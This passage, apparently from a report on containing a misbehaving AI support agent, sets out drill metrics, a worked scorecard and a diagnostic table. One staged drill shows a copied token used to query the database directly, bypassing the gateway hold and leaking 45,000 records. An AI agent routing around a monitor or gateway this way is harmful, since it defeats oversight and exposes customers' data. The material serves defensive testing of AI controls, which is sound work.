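AWS recommends quarterly containment tests that cover isolation, fallback paths and evidence capture. The company should also test restoration, which was the slow part at both Railway and DigitalOcean. It should repeat the automated tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the rules.

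### The scorecard

Four measures cover most of what the company needs to know:

- **Loss before cut-off** comes from the staged downloads. If the monitor misses one, the loss is the whole table.
- **Time to contain**, as in the runbook, ends only when the database refuses every copy of the token. Dehghantanha suggests reporting the slowest results as well as the median.
- **Wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 sessions** is the number of legitimate sessions stopped, divided by all sessions and multiplied by 1,000.
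- **Time to restore** runs from the stop until the user's work continues, not just until access returns.

Suppose the support agent runs 450,000 sessions in a quarter, and the monitor pauses every session that exceeds 150 records. The company also stages ten downloads.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before cut-off, median drill | 10 records | 10 records |
| Loss before cut-off, worst drill | 1,000 records | 45,000 records |
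| Time to contain, median drill | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time to contain, slowest drill | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 sessions | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Time to restore, median | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time to restore, slowest 5% of cases | 1 hour | Nearly 7 hours or more |

The company contained every drill within its target time but still lost 45,000 records in one of them. In that drill, a tester used a copied token to query the database directly while the gateway was holding the original session. The tester read 1,000 records a second for 45 seconds, until revocation took effect. Faster revocation would reduce the loss, but the better fix is to make the database refuse connections that bypass the gateway.

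The 450 wrongful cut-offs cost $22,500. If 80% of them involve businesses with many accounts, the separate limit suggested earlier could reduce the rate to 0.2 and the cost to $4,500. Someone should check a sample of the sessions counted as wrongful, because an employee who approves every request without reading it will make harmful sessions look legitimate.

The median time to restore is good, but some waits are long because a third of the pauses happen between midnight and 08:00, when no reviewer is on duty. Hiring a night reviewer to handle one or two pauses a night would be expensive. The company could instead let sessions with only one warning signal continue at night within the data budget. In a 20-minute session, that would expose at most 110 more records after the first 150.

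The measures are most useful together. Switching the monitor off would eliminate wrongful cut-offs, but the next drill would lose all 200,000 records.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quick containment, large loss | A very fast tool, or a route around the gateway | Database queries with no matching gateway call |
| Slow containment, small loss | The hold works but revocation is slow | The last service to accept the old token |
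| Wrongful cut-offs jump on one day | A changed rule, tool or table | That day's software releases |
| Wrongful cut-offs stay high | One limit for different kinds of work | Which customers the monitor stops |
| Quick decision, slow restoration | Systems that have to recover one after another, as at Railway | The order in which they restart |
| Slow decision, quick restoration | Reviews waiting in an ordinary queue, as at DigitalOcean | Staff hours and ticket priority |
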